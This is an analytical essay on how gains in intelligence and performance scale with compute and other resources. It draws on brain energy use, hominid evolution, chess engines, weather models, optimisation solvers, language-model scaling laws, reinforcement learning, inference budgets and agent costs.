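An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of about 97 watts. According to Yudkowsky, the brain uses about 20 per cent of that, or roughly 20 watts. A single H100 GPU can draw 700 watts. Human-level intelligence can therefore run on roughly 20 watts, and any theory that puts the minimum far above that must be wrong.

Learning needn't take much energy either. A brain running at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, or $350 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. This leaves out teachers, food for the rest of the body and everything that earlier generations discovered. More importantly, it leaves out the resources needed to find the brain's design. An AI system that tries to improve itself needs resources for that kind of search, and we can't estimate them from the brain's low energy use.

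Bowyer hoped that comparing species would show how the resources needed for intelligence grow. Gwern has made a rough comparison using neuron counts: a fly has about 250,000, a mouse 71 million, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A mouse doesn't seem 284 times as smart as a fly, so returns to neurons apparently diminish. But humans can do vastly more than cats with only about 113 times as many neurons. The returns could look logarithmic or like a power law, depending on how we score a cat's intelligence, and elephants, with 267 billion neurons, don't fit either curve unless we adjust for body size.

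### What evolution paid for human intelligence

Yudkowsky cites the evolution of the human brain as evidence against the view that steady gains in intelligence always need exponentially growing hardware. Our brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees. Modern humans evolved from *Australopithecus*, an ape-like relative of ours, over some five million years without a hundredfold increase in brain size. He thinks most of the gain in intelligence came from better "algorithms", meaning changes in how the brain works.

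He also argues from the brain's energy use. A mutation might let the brain do the same work on 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking brought little benefit, brains would shrink and save the energy. Brains grew instead, so over much of this period the benefits of larger brains must have outweighed the extra energy they used.

Yudkowsky also considers how long the steps took. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each step had been ten times as hard as the last, the second should have taken about 32 million years. He admits that these three species are arbitrary markers and that nobody has measured the gain in intelligence between them. But he thinks brain sizes, tools and other remains suggest that progress was steady or somewhat accelerating.

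One objection is Bowyer's point that evolution's search took three billion years and so used enormous resources. But that figure also creates a problem for logarithmic returns. Five million years add less than 0.2 per cent to three billion, so if returns to the whole search had been logarithmic, the last five million years should have achieved almost nothing. A defender of logarithmic returns could reply that earlier evolution mostly selected for other things, and that selection for intelligence became far stronger in our ancestors. If it became a thousand times stronger, the last 1.8 million years would be equivalent to 1.8 billion years at the earlier rate.

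Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of N individuals, and spreading takes about 2 × ln(N) / s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations to do so. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If each new mutation had helped much less than the one before, evolution would have nearly stopped.

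This limits how far the benefit to survival and reproduction can have fallen, but the benefit to thinking may have fallen much further. Yudkowsky concedes that competition for mates, for example, might have rewarded being only slightly smarter than one's rivals. Gwern's point about contests weakens the evidence from hominid evolution, because the more a tiny advantage can decide a contest, the less we can infer from hominids' success about how much smarter each mutation made them.

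Engineers may also need a different amount of effort than evolution did. They can plan several changes together and adopt a better design as soon as they find one, without waiting 875 generations for it to spread. Yudkowsky therefore expects each step to be easier for them. He admits that this doesn't determine how difficulty changes from one step to the next, since the early steps could be much easier for engineers and the later ones only slightly easier. Evolution's success in producing human intelligence is only weak evidence that it was easy to find, because any observers must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens.

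Culture is a rival explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees. No individual brain could have worked out how to get to the Moon. Much of the gap may come from language and writing, which let large populations build up knowledge over centuries. If so, our ancestors may have crossed a threshold that can be crossed only once, and further improvements in brains might bring much less. Yudkowsky raises this objection and replies that people still share knowledge very badly compared with machines that could copy entire skills, so we may be only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold. But he accepts that the first 1 per cent might have been worth more than all the rest.

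I think the cultural explanation also changes what we should count as input. Brains grew only fourfold, but the number of people rose from a few million before farming to about eight billion today, and many of them spend years at school. If human achievements come from all those brains working together, the resources behind those achievements grew far more than brain size suggests. We can't tell from the fossil record how much more intelligence those resources produced, because it provides no scale for intelligence. In computer chess, researchers can vary the computing power and measure the change in playing strength on a rating scale.

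## What has more computing power bought in chess, weather forecasting and other fields?

Thompson and colleagues compiled the longest record of what people have gained from faster computers. It covers two games, chess and Go, and three practical tasks: forecasting the weather, predicting how proteins fold and finding oil. For each one, they fitted a straight line to the performance of many systems:

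performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The slope b is the gain from ten times as much computing power.

| Field and measure | Data points | Yearly growth in computing power | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo rating | 31 | 38% | 242 points | 88% |
| Go, Elo rating | 104 | 95% | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather, error in three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | 51% | 0.33 °F less error | 94% |
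| Protein folding, score from 0 to 100 | 5 | 145% | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil, success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 33 | 70% | 43 percentage points | 85% |

The chess programs range from a novice-level program from 1957 to a 2019 program far stronger than any human. A player with an advantage of 242 Elo points can expect to win about 80 per cent of the points in a match. The weather data come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose average error in forecasting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. That took about eight tenfold increases in computing power.

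Weather models need a lot of computation because they divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the length of each side gives eight times as many boxes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used boxes 210 kilometres wide in 1979 and 9 kilometres wide in 2016.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear improvement in all five fields has depended on exponential growth in computing power. If they are right, the history of computing supports the stronger claim that even linear gains need exponentially growing inputs, at least when the input is compute.

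The evidence is much better for some fields than for others. For protein folding, a review of about 200 papers yielded computing power figures for only five systems. For oil exploration, three of the four companies chosen for study had to be dropped, leaving only BP. The BP figure also depends on a correction for easy oil fields running out, estimated at 14 percentage points a year for a fixed amount of computing. BP's computing power grew so steadily that it is hard to separate its effect from that of the passing years.

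A power law fits some of the data about as well as the logarithmic formula does. In Go it explains 63 per cent of the variation, against 49 per cent for the logarithmic formula, although these percentages aren't strictly comparable because one refers to the rating and the other to its logarithm. But the exponents are small, between 0.02 and 0.11. With an exponent of 0.05, as in chess and Go, doubling the output takes about a million times as much computing power, which in practice is hardly better than logarithmic returns.

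### Two trends that rose together

Programmers were also improving their algorithms during these decades, and the formula has no term for algorithms. In the chess data, ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, while computing power rose by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 269 points per tenfold increase in computing power, close to the 242 in the table. The result would be the same even if better algorithms had produced nearly all of the improvement. The high share of variation explained doesn't separate the two causes either, because any two quantities that rise steadily for sixty years will be strongly correlated.

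Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers have tested the effect of compute directly. NOAA, for example, can let a forecast run for two hours instead of one to see whether a computer twice as fast would be worth buying. They add that organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, which they would be unlikely to do if the machines didn't help. Both points are good evidence that compute improves performance, but not that a tenfold increase adds 242 Elo points rather than 100.

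A standard check is to compare changes in computing power with changes in performance from one data point to the next, instead of comparing their levels. In Go, the estimate falls only slightly, to 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power. In oil it halves, to 22 percentage points. In chess it falls to 93 points, and computing power explains only 3 per cent of the variation. For weather, the effect on three-day forecasts falls to 0.21 °F, and there is no statistically significant effect on forecasts for four to seven days ahead. This is a harsh test, because it only detects benefits that appear immediately, and programmers may need years to make full use of a new computer. Even so, the chess result means that better algorithms could explain much of the improvement in chess.

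### Old chess programs on new computers

Chess allows a cleaner test, because old programs still run. A LessWrong user called hippke imitated slower computers by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a strong program from 2016, could search. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke's first post on the experiment, Stockfish 8 would have played at the level of world champion Garry Kasparov on a 486 desktop computer from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

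That date was probably too early. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, by hippke, uses Stockfish's measured speed on old machines and revises the date to 1997. The chess programs of the time didn't reach that level on ordinary PCs until about 2006. On this estimate, better algorithms gave the same improvement as roughly ten years of hardware progress.

The same experiment shows how more compute affects an unchanged program. In each row below, Stockfish 8 could search eight times as many positions as in the row above.

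| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Gain from the last eightfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1,903 | |
| 34,100 | 2,716 | 813 |
| 273,100 | 3,030 | 314 |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 | 210 |
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 62 |

The last column shrinks from 813 points to 62. It would be constant if returns were logarithmic, so the returns to compute on a fixed program are worse than logarithmic at the top of the range. The straight line that Thompson and colleagues found over sixty years must therefore be partly due to programmers, who kept replacing programs before their returns ran out. The gains shrink faster in some programs than in others, though. Houdini 3, a rival of Stockfish from 2013, kept benefiting from extra compute for longer. Stockfish's developers also test most changes in very short games, so they may have tuned it for small amounts of computation.

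In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) did the opposite test, running Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, on a modern server. Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium from 1994. Stockfish 13 is rated about 3,630 on a modern computer, 1,215 points higher. With roughly 200 times its original computing power, Rebel played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. From these results, hippke estimated Rebel's new rating at 2,689. Faster hardware had closed 274 points of the gap, or 23 per cent, and the other 77 per cent was due to the algorithm.

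That is about 120 points per tenfold increase in computing power, half of what Thompson and colleagues found. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on 18 draws and combines ratings from two lists. Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 points per tenfold increase in speed when they planned the machine, so 120 may be too low for programs running on the hardware of their own time.

Over a shorter period, hippke found a more even split between hardware and algorithms. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster in those years, and giving Stockfish 3 that speedup closed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap in playing strength, depending on which rating list is used to measure it. In terms of computation, algorithms therefore improved by about five doublings in eight years and hardware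 by about three.

These tests can give very different results, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano explains in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. In his hypothetical example, a new program beats an old one using 1 per cent of the old hardware, which suggests that algorithms have become 100 times more efficient. But to compete with the new program running on new hardware, the old program would need 10,000 times as much of that hardware, which suggests a factor of 10,000. Programmers write for the computers they have, so part of what looks like a better algorithm is a better way to use a big computer, which nobody had a reason to look for when computers were small.

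The cost of the computers behind the top chess programs did not track their computing power or the programs' playing strength. Thompson and colleagues found that it peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and then fell, while the programs kept improving. Cheaper chips (Moore's law) and better algorithms more than made up for the smaller budgets. In Go, costs peaked again in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

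### Where algorithms kept pace with hardware

Chess might be unusual, so we should also look at problems that companies pay to solve. Linear programming finds the best plan under a list of constraints, such as the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a nutritional standard. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send, which makes the problem much harder.

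In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared commercial solvers from around 2001 with their successors on the same modern computer to measure the improvement in software. They also ran an old solver on both a Pentium III and the modern computer to measure the improvement in hardware.

| Type of problem | Speed-up from hardware | Speed-up from algorithms | Combined |
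|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 20-fold | 9-fold | 180-fold |
| Mixed-integer programming | 20-fold | 50-fold | 1,000-fold |

On average, hardware contributed more than algorithms to speedups in linear programming, while the reverse was true in mixed-integer programming. But these averages cover only problems that the old programs could solve within a day. Of 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard collection, 149 could not be solved by any of the old programs in 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new programs typically solved them in under two minutes. Giving the old programs more time helped little, since only 14 problems across all the tests took them between two and 24 hours. For many of these problems, no realistic amount of hardware could have made up for the lack of better algorithms.

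Estimates of the algorithmic speed-up vary widely. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the speed of solving mixed-integer programs doubled every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, a gain of nearly 700,000-fold. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a 780,000-fold speed-up from algorithms between 1991 and 2015, and a 570,000-fold speed-up from hardware over almost the same period. By comparison, a 50-fold gain in two decades is one doubling every three and a half years.

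Part of the difference may be that progress was faster in the 1990s, and part comes from how researchers treat problems that the old program never finishes. If Koch and colleagues treat each of those problems as finished exactly at the time limit, the speed-up on one collection is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. They prefer to report the 50-fold gain and the newly solvable problems separately, which seems right to me. They also warn that each new algorithmic idea helps a smaller share of problems than the last, although the programs were still improving with every release.

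The other well-documented case is SAT, the general form of the 3-SAT problem. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared new programs on a 1999 computer with old programs on a 2019 computer. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved by three programs of each generation.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
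|---|---|---|
| Programs from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Programs from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one. If a problem counts as solved when any of a team's programs solves it, each team solved 124 problems.

Better hardware alone added 27 solved problems and better software alone added 41, for a total of 68, but together they added 138. About half of the improvement therefore came from combining the two, and it makes little sense to credit that half to either one. How much the hardware helped also depended heavily on the program. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. These results show how effective compute, which simply multiplies hardware by algorithms, can mislead.

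### Learned models in biology and weather forecasting

Two of the five protein-folding systems in Thompson and colleagues' data, AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, are neural networks from Google DeepMind. Fitting one line through all five points therefore attributes the gains from switching to neural networks to compute. An appendix contains a better test, in which the team behind Rosetta, an older program, gave it more compute without changing its method. According to the regression table, each tenfold increase raised the score by only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, although the text describes the gains as 3 to 8 per cent. If the table is right, extra compute alone accounts for roughly a tenth of the headline figure of 6.7 points, or less, and the rest would have come from methods that could make better use of compute.

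In weather forecasting, learned models have broken the old relationship even more clearly. A conventional model calculates how air moves from the laws of physics. A learned model is a neural network that predicts the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in decades of past weather. In December 2025, NOAA put such a model into daily use. It produces a 16-day forecast with 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of NOAA's physics model, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), and does better on many large-scale features and on the tracks of tropical cyclones. On the historical trend, cutting compute by a factor of 333 should have made three-day temperature forecasts about 0.8 °F worse. (The comparison is rough, because the historical data count the capacity of NOAA's whole computer system and not the cost of one forecast.)

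When ECMWF put its own machine-learning model into service, it reported that the model outperformed physics models by up to 20 per cent on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast (ECMWF, 2025). *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official US forecasts in the 2026 hurricane season up to early September.

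Physics models still outperform learned models in some important cases. The Korean review *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026) describes a May 2026 study in which ECMWF's physics model consistently beat three learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The learned models presumably did worse because they had few or no examples of such weather to learn from. The learned ensemble that ECMWF introduced in July 2025 also uses a coarser grid, with boxes 31 kilometres wide, compared with 9 kilometres for its physics-based counterpart. NOAA gets its best results from an ensemble that combines both kinds of model.

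NOAA's percentages also leave out the computation used to train the learned models, as CBS News notes. Suppose training used as much computation as 1,000 physics forecasts. An agency that makes four forecasts a day would save that much in about eight months, so training alone need not cancel the savings. The percentages also leave out the computation used to produce the training data, which is a bigger omission. NOAA built its learned ensemble by retraining GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, on reconstructions of past weather. Agencies had made these reconstructions on supercomputers by combining observations with physics models, which were themselves developed using decades of exponentially growing compute.

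ECMWF's learned ensemble still needs a physics model every day to work out the current state of the atmosphere before it can start. That may change, because an experimental system described in ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) skips this step and makes forecasts in real time directly from the readings of satellites, weather stations and other instruments.

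## How fast do AI models improve as they get more compute?

Chess and weather programs changed along with the computers that ran them, so it is hard to tell how much the computers contributed. Developers of language models can test the effect of compute more cleanly by training a series of models with the same method, varying only the size, data and compute, and measuring how well each model predicts text. Since 2024 they have also used growing amounts of compute to train models on practice problems after the main training run and to let them reason for longer when someone uses them. All of these methods improve performance, but the amount of compute needed for a given gain varies enormously.

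### How researchers measure and predict loss

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if p is 1, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 2.30 if p is 0.1. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text. When a model sees each text only once, its loss on the training text is close to its loss on new text.

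A model with an average loss of L is about as uncertain as someone choosing among e^L equally likely tokens. At a loss of 1.94, that is about seven tokens.

Researchers fit a scaling law by training many small models and plotting loss against compute on logarithmic axes. A straight line on this graph represents a power law, and its slope is the exponent, which is small for these laws. They then extend the line to predict the loss of a model they haven't trained. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), scaling laws became influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude.

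Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Each law describes what happens when one input is scarce and the others are plentiful:

- loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model)
- loss is proportional to D^(−0.095), where D is the number of training tokens
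- loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), where C is training compute, divided efficiently between model size and data

Under the last formula, ten times the compute cuts loss by 11 per cent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and a hundred times the compute cuts it by 21 per cent. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2²⁰).

These formulas let loss fall all the way to zero, and that can't be right for ordinary text. No amount of compute will tell a model which name comes after "My sister is called". In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor:

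L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the unpredictability that remains however good the model is. The second term is the loss from too small a model, and the third is the loss from too little data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations (*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, 2026), so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer has to trade model size against data.

Kaplan's team advised developers to increase model size faster than data. Hoffmann's team used larger models and a more careful set-up, and found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. GPT-3 and other large models of the time were therefore trained on too little text for their size, and their developers could have reached a lower loss with the same compute.

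Hoffmann's formula has needed corrections too. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same training runs and found a higher floor. The formula also assumes that a model never sees the same text twice, though developers often reuse text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the formula often fits worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither Kaplan's team nor Hoffmann's checked its predictions on larger models. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so in 2024.

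The exponents can also change with the training data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained small models to predict random walks through a random network and found that their loss followed power laws, even though there were none in the network or the walks. In experiments with language, the exponent for data changed with how unpredictable the text was. Different training data could therefore bring better or worse returns than researchers have measured so far.

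### What ten and a hundred times the compute do

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Suppose a developer starts from Chinchilla and increases compute tenfold twice, each time multiplying both model size and training data by the square root of ten.

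| Compute | Floor | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 10 times | 1.69 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 |
| 100 times | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

The total falls by only 3.7 per cent with ten times the compute and 6.3 per cent with a hundred times, because most of it is a floor that more compute can't reduce. The reducible part, which is the sum of the two middle columns, falls from 0.247 to 0.175 (29 per cent) with ten times the compute and to 0.124 (half) with a hundred times.

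How much of a model's loss can be removed depends on the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. Nobody can observe the floor directly, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it at 1.82. With their constants, Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.16 above the floor, and a tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of that gap.

### Is intelligence the logarithm of resources?

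In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", where the resources are mainly training compute, data and inference compute. He added, citing the scaling laws, that a developer can apparently spend any amount of money and get continuous, predictable gains.

The scaling laws support the claim that progress is predictable better than the claim that it is logarithmic. In the table above, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.072 and the second by only 0.051, so returns measured by loss are worse than logarithmic. If intelligence is defined as the inverse of reducible loss, it follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.15, and a hundredfold increase in compute doubles it. Altman's rule holds if intelligence is defined as the logarithm of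 that inverse, because each tenfold increase in compute then adds nearly the same amount. The formula doesn't determine which of these measures should be called intelligence.

The scaling laws also cannot support a claim about arbitrary amounts of money. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the pattern as holding over "large but finite regimes". Altman's claim includes the compute used to run a model, but the formulas have no term for it.

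Scores support his rule more directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, which fits the rule well. So do the results of Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained programs by trial and error to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They rated the programs by Elo, comparing two programs' scores on the same level and counting the higher scorer as the winner. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, and the rule predicted results at up to a hundred times the compute. These gains are close to the 242 points that Thompson and colleagues found in chess.

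However, Elo is a logarithmic scale. A gain of 241 points multiplies the odds of winning by about four, so the same results follow a power law if we measure odds instead. Scaling also isn't always regular. In Craftax, the best model size did not always grow with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that some games may have no scaling law.

### Ord's case that the returns are poor

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord defines accuracy as the inverse of loss. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, the compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely regard a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow faster than about the third power. Ord also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor. He writes that a perceptible improvement is no great achievement at that scale, because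 in most of life we would expect one from 70 times the resources.

Ord's 20th-power figure counts the irreducible loss as error, which makes returns look worse than they are. If we measure only the reducible loss in the worked example, the compute required grows as between the sixth and seventh power of accuracy. Even then, halving the reducible loss every year would take a hundredfold increase in compute every year. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, each halving would take two years.

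On this evidence, Hawkins' claim that exponential improvement needs exponentially growing compute holds for pretraining with a fixed method. The stronger claim, that even steady gains need exponentially growing compute, holds for scores such as the Epoch index but not for the inverse of reducible loss. With an exponent of 0.15, the difference matters little in practice, because doubling that inverse a second time multiplies the compute needed by another hundred.

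Ord thinks the laboratories were right that they had room to spend thousands of times more, and that the possible benefits might justify the cost. The cost of a small improvement doesn't determine its value.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning (RL) that follows, it tries problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. At first, RL used little compute compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on RL for its model R1-Zero, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute.

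Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how scores rise with RL compute. In their longest run, a model with 8 billion parameters practised maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted this formula to the first half of the run and used it to predict the second half:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent so far, and M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. The prediction was accurate, and the score levelled off at about 65 per cent on problems held back from training. A power law fitted to the same first half had given a ceiling of 100 per cent.

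For their best method, B was about 2 in one set of comparisons. The formula then gives:

| Compute | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| M / 2 | 20% |
| M | 50% |
| 2M | 80% |
| 8M | 98% |

Going from 20 to 80 per cent of the gain takes four times the compute, and another fourfold increase adds only 18 points. This is cheap while it lasts and then nearly worthless. (The fit leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise fastest.)

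The ceiling depends on the model and the training method, though. In one test, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent. A much larger model surpassed the small model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, and its ceiling was far higher. A developer who reaches the flat part of one curve can therefore sometimes move to a better one by using a bigger model or doing more research.

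Other teams find different shapes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that this S-curve and a simple logarithmic rule both fit the data almost perfectly. Reaching the flat part usually takes far more compute than most teams have, so their data can't distinguish the two. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in maths but less so in coding and planning. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some studies report saturating scores and others a power law in loss. These findings needn't conflict, because scores can't exceed 100 per cent, a limit that doesn't apply to loss.

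### Ten thousand times the compute?

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) gives the most pessimistic estimate for frontier models. It starts from two graphs that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model, showing accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths contest for school students. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later graph for o3, the next model, shows a rise from 26 to 88 per cent over a similar range.

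Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each new GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the compute of the one before. Other researchers estimate that an equal gain takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, the same gain takes a million times the RL compute.

Labs could afford such increases only because RL started with so little compute. If RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, raising it tenfold increases the total by about 9 per cent. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. By Ord's calculation, a further millionfold increase would use five years of the world's electricity production.

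The arithmetic about the small base seems right and doesn't depend on the exact slope, which is much less certain. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and that the graphs contain few points. It also expects that RL methods have improved since o1 and o3, when RL was too small a share of OpenAI's costs for the company to worry much about efficiency. As evidence, it cites Khatri and colleagues, whose best method had more than twice the slope of a common older one.

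The estimates are far apart. In the formula from that work, B would have to be about 0.3 instead of 2 for a model to need 10,000 times the compute to go from 20 to 80 per cent of its possible gain. But Khatri's model was small, and its score approached a ceiling of 65 per cent on one kind of problem, so we can't infer the slope for a frontier model from this result.

Readers raised further objections under *How well does RL scale?*, a copy of the essay on a discussion forum. Ord had attributed the poor returns partly to how little a model learns from each RL attempt, which may take thousands of tokens and end in a single "right" or "wrong". One objection was that if this made RL 10,000 times less efficient at every stage, the whole curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic scale but keep the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if the inefficiency got worse as training went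 on.

Another reader argued that Ord was comparing the wrong things, because more inference compute helps an old model only up to a plateau. RL raises that plateau, so developers get abilities that the old model could not have reached with any amount of extra reasoning. Ord largely agreed, but replied that most of the benefit comes from making longer reasoning useful, and users pay for that reasoning each time they use the model. If an improvement the size of a GPT generation took 1,000 times the inference compute at today's prices, someone who pays about a dollar a day for a chatbot would have to pay $1,000 a day.

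### Longer reasoning

A developer pays for training once and can spread the bill over all users. Inference compute is a cost of every query, and on a fixed model it usually brings diminishing returns. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives a formula for the case where a model makes k attempts at a problem and needs only one of them to succeed:

ln(success rate) ≈ a × k^b, where a and b are negative

With invented values of a = −2 and b = −0.5, one attempt succeeds 14 per cent of the time. A hundred attempts raise the rate to 82 per cent, and 10,000 raise it to 98 per cent. The first hundredfold increase adds 68 percentage points and the second adds 16.

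*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest source of measured curves. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, let models work far longer than usual and submit many answers. The table shows the average gain for six models when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the highest level in the study. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

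| Benchmark | Tokens per attempt | Gain in percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
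| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

At these rates, gaining ten more points takes about seven times as many tokens on FrontierMath and about 40 times as many on Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, models gained almost nothing from 625 times as many tokens. The budget on TerminalBench rose by just 37 per cent, which is too little to conclude from the third column that scores have saturated.

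The gains behind these averages differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they weren't. Scores count the best of all the answers a model submitted, so a user who doesn't know which answer is best would get worse results.

All these gains are far below the 30 points per tenfold increase that Ord read from the o1 graph. This is probably because o1 was on the steep middle of an S-curve, while McFadyen's models started from budgets that were already large. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, also warns against assuming one shape. It says that logarithmic returns and power laws are common, but that there may be no consistent relationship at all.

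More reasoning can even make a model's answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found cases in which models that reasoned for longer abandoned correct answers. Users also pay more for the longer reasoning, since 8,000 tokens cost 16 times as much as 500.

### What agents cost per hour

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use the most inference compute. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025, Ord asked whether their time horizons were growing because of rising spending. He used a METR graph of time horizon against spending to calculate an hourly cost, which is the cost of a task divided by the time a human needs for it. If tasks get three times as long and cost three times as much, the hourly cost stays the same and agents remain as competitive as before.

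On Ord's reading, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for tasks of 45 minutes and $120 an hour, about what a human software engineer costs, for tasks of two hours. The total was therefore roughly $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one. A task 2.7 times as long cost 25 times as much, so over this range the time horizon grew as about the 0.3 power of spending. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

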